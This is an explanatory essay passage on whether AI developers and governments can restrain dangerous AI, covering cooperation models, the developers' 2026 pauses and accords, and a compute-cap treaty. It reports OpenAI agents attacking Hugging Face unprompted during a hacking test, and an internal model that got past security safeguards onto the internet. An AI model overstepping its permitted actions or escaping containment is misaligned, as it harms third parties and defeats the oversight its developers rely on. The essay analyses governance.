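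Critics doubt that one system could do so much. If AI improves gradually and many systems have similar abilities, the people defending against a dangerous one will have comparable systems. Even a very intelligent system would need laboratories, factories and power supplies to change the physical world, and those take time to build. On this view, restraint by most developers might be enough, as it is with most other technologies.

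An incident in July 2026 is some evidence for both sides. A large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Nobody had asked them to attack it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, acknowledged that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

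Even that would be less than 1 per cent of the world's yearly output, far short of what Bostrom counts as devastation. Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing, but the attack doesn't show how far. It does show that restraint is not entirely up to the developer, because an AI company's systems may do something nobody at the company decided on. The company's p has to include that chance.

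### How many developers would have to hold back

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all train very large models in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others do so in China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. So two or three companies might have to hold back if only the newest models were dangerous, and around ten if models a year behind were dangerous too. Nearly all of them are subject to the US or Chinese government, so those two governments could in principle restrain them.

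The number of actors who must hold back grows quickly when developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers set in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy the model, run it and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2026 that openly released models were about four months behind the best ones. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January, an open one might have it by May, and nobody could recall the copies. The four-month gap is an average for general ability, so a particular dangerous skill could take longer to spread, and developers could decide not to publish a model that had it.

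Training also gets cheaper. If training a model with some dangerous ability cost $1 billion and the cost halved every year, it would cost about $31 million after five years and less than $1 million after ten, which a small company or a well-funded sect could afford. Anyone who stole the model's weights would avoid even that cost. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies.

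It matters how many developers there are partly because each has to trust the others. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, modelled groups of researchers who can pay a cost to follow a voluntary rule. If too few follow it, everybody risks a loss, including those who paid. Paying is worthwhile only if

(chance that one's own compliance decides the outcome) × (average loss if the rule fails) ≥ cost of complying

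Suppose a rule against developing dangerous AI works only if every company complies. Complying costs a company 10 per cent of its wealth, and the rule's failure would cost it 50 per cent on average. Complying is then worthwhile only if the company sees at least a 20 per cent chance that all the others will comply. With five companies, it has to be about 67 per cent sure of each of the others, and with twenty, 92 per cent. If it expects the rule's failure to cost it only 12 per cent, it has to be 96 per cent sure of each of the others even in a group of five.

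In LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, where people tend to copy whoever is doing better, cooperation was also more likely when groups were small, the sacrifice required was low and people thought the risk was high. They were studying ethical guidelines, not catastrophes, but the same conditions matter here. There are still few leading AI developers, and in 2026 several of them said publicly that the risk was high. But holding back would have required a large sacrifice.

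### What developers did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Only one company at a time can have such a lead, so if every developer adopted this rule, at most one would pause at a time, and perhaps none would when the leading companies are only a few months apart.

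If each company promised to pause if every rival did, a single refusal would release them all, and none would have broken its promise. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* says Anthropic made a pledge of this type and dismisses it as one "that never has to be kept".

OpenAI has paused work on its models without waiting for anyone else. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its newest models. In September, after an internal model got past security safeguards and onto the internet, it stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said this had put it at a competitive disadvantage. A company can evidently pause despite competition, but OpenAI did so only after its systems had misbehaved. That would be too late if the first serious incident were the catastrophe.

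In his September essay, Amodei proposed slowing AI development without halting it. He called this "pacing the frontier", which is also the title of an open letter he linked to. The first of his three steps, and the only one Anthropic took on its own, was a promise to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the third was for governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The second step may need new laws, because competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

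Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to accept outside evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but did not back any specific policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which accused the plan's supporters of trying to hold back China and preserve American dominance. That suspicion is understandable, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, and a slowdown proposed by the leaders can look to a country that is behind like a way for them to stay ahead.

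On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. It also contains no commitment to refrain from training a model.

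Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has large benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Yet Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, while it improved security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). It also promised not to use a new frontier model to develop more capable ones for the first 14 days after training. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

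Six weeks is about a third of the four months by which open models trail the best ones, so the delay was a real sacrifice, but others could not easily check it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. The author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because it also told investors about the delay, and lying to them would have been legally risky. Embedded evaluators, who have since started work at Anthropic, could make such claims easier to verify.

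Another objection is that Anthropic helps create the race it wants to slow. Amodei says that Anthropic has more influence in moving rivals towards safer practices if it is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this pushes others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards safety, and that Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

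On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before each new level. UA.News notes that OpenAI didn't say what would happen to a company that broke the limits. One proposed measure is how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate this differently. Such a limit would be closer to Schelling's "some gas" than to "no gas", because two companies could each believe the other had cheated.

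| Step in 2026 | Type | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February policy | Conditional on a significant lead | Anthropic's development, if safeguards are inadequate |
| OpenAI's pauses | Unilateral and temporary | Parts of OpenAI's own training |
| Embedded evaluators | Unilateral at Anthropic, then matched by OpenAI | Nothing directly, but evaluators can report broken promises |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with six companies | Careless monitoring and testing, but not training |
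| Anthropic's delay and 14-day rule | Unilateral | The timing of its next model and some uses of new ones |

None of these steps is legally binding. California and the European Union have binding rules for the largest models, but these mainly cover safety plans, risk assessments and incident reports, and do not limit how capable a model can be. Amodei wants a federal law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. In September, senators went further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Maura Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

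The Democrats' large gains in the November elections made legislation more likely, but Trump could veto it. Congress can override a veto with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, so even if all of them voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. A law would also apply only in the United States.

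Talks between the United States and China have produced even less restraint. In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel might stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't require either one to limit the AI it builds. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

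The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement concerns how armies use AI, so companies in both countries can go on building more powerful systems. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

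### A treaty that counts computation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, now wants the kind of worldwide halt that he once considered impossible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four of the institute's researchers, contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would let people keep using current, safe AI while stopping dangerous advances. A 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons for a similar purpose.

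The 2025 proposal would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ basic arithmetic operations and require monitoring of training runs above 10²². Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times the proposed limit for training. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, in facilities that inspectors could monitor. Member states would outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. If a state broke the rules, members could start with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, disable its data centres.

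Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a single group of chips small enough to escape the rule isn't much of a threat. But if somebody could link a hundred such groups over the internet without losing speed, the same work would take less than three weeks. Inspectors would therefore also need informants and records of who had bought the chips.

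Better AI methods are harder to control than chips. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, after five years a model at the legal limit could do what would take 32 times as much computation today, which is more than GPT-4 used. The proposal therefore restricts research as well as chips. But a useful idea can fit in a notebook, and a government hiding a few dozen mathematicians would be much harder to catch than one hiding a data centre. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be enough if governments adopted it now. They acknowledge that new methods could weaken it and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

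The treaty wouldn't need every country's consent, since the coalition could deny chips to those that refused to join. It would still depend on both its leading members, the United States and China. If each had a 2 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the other, the chance that both would stay for twenty years would be about 45 per cent.

### Chips and bombs

Supporters of a treaty often compare advanced chips to enriched uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them. Chips also become outdated within several years, whereas plutonium remains usable for thousands, so a country that lost its supply of chips would gradually fall behind.

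The comparison is much weaker for software. Unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen model can be copied and run on as many computers as the thief can get. Large data centres are as hard to hide as CFC-11 in the air, but the work inside them can be concealed, much like a secret biological weapons programme. A data centre training a forbidden model may look the same from outside as one running a model for customers, so inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing.

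Defecting on AI could also be far more profitable for private investors than nuclear weapons ever were. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to UA.News.

In the eighty-one years since Nagasaki, states have refrained from using in war the nuclear weapons they had already built. If merely building a certain AI system is dangerous, the better comparison is with efforts to stop states from getting the bomb. Most countries able to build nuclear weapons don't have them. That is an impressive result for nuclear weapons, but the same result would be a disaster if one developer building the AI system were enough to cause a catastrophe. Governments had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima before they began to restrain one another, and no AI disaster has yet made the danger as obvious.

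### Technologies that people gave up

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas studied technologies that states and scientists had abandoned or limited. He argued that people underestimate how common restraint is, because a technology that nobody built is easy to overlook. He disputed some people's view that restraint is hopeless because somebody always builds a technology that is valuable enough.

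*Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, lists human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power among the technologies that people had slowed or avoided despite strong reasons to pursue them. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

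These cases are good evidence that profit or usefulness doesn't make a technology inevitable. Most of them provide little evidence about whether every actor would hold back, because the restraint didn't have to be universal to achieve its purpose. A country that stops building nuclear power stations avoids the risk of an accident at new stations of its own, whatever other countries do. Regulators can also fine or close a company that breaks their rules, but no international body can do this to AI developers.

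Scientists broadly agreed not to start pregnancies with gene-edited human embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and few if any have followed him. The agreement has worked fairly well as a rule of medical ethics, but a ban on an AI system that could cause a global catastrophe would fail if even one developer broke it.

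Several of Grace's cases were long delays rather than permanent bans, and a delay could be valuable in AI development. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make them safer. Developers would have to hold back together only for that long, but that is still many times longer than any delay they accepted in 2026.
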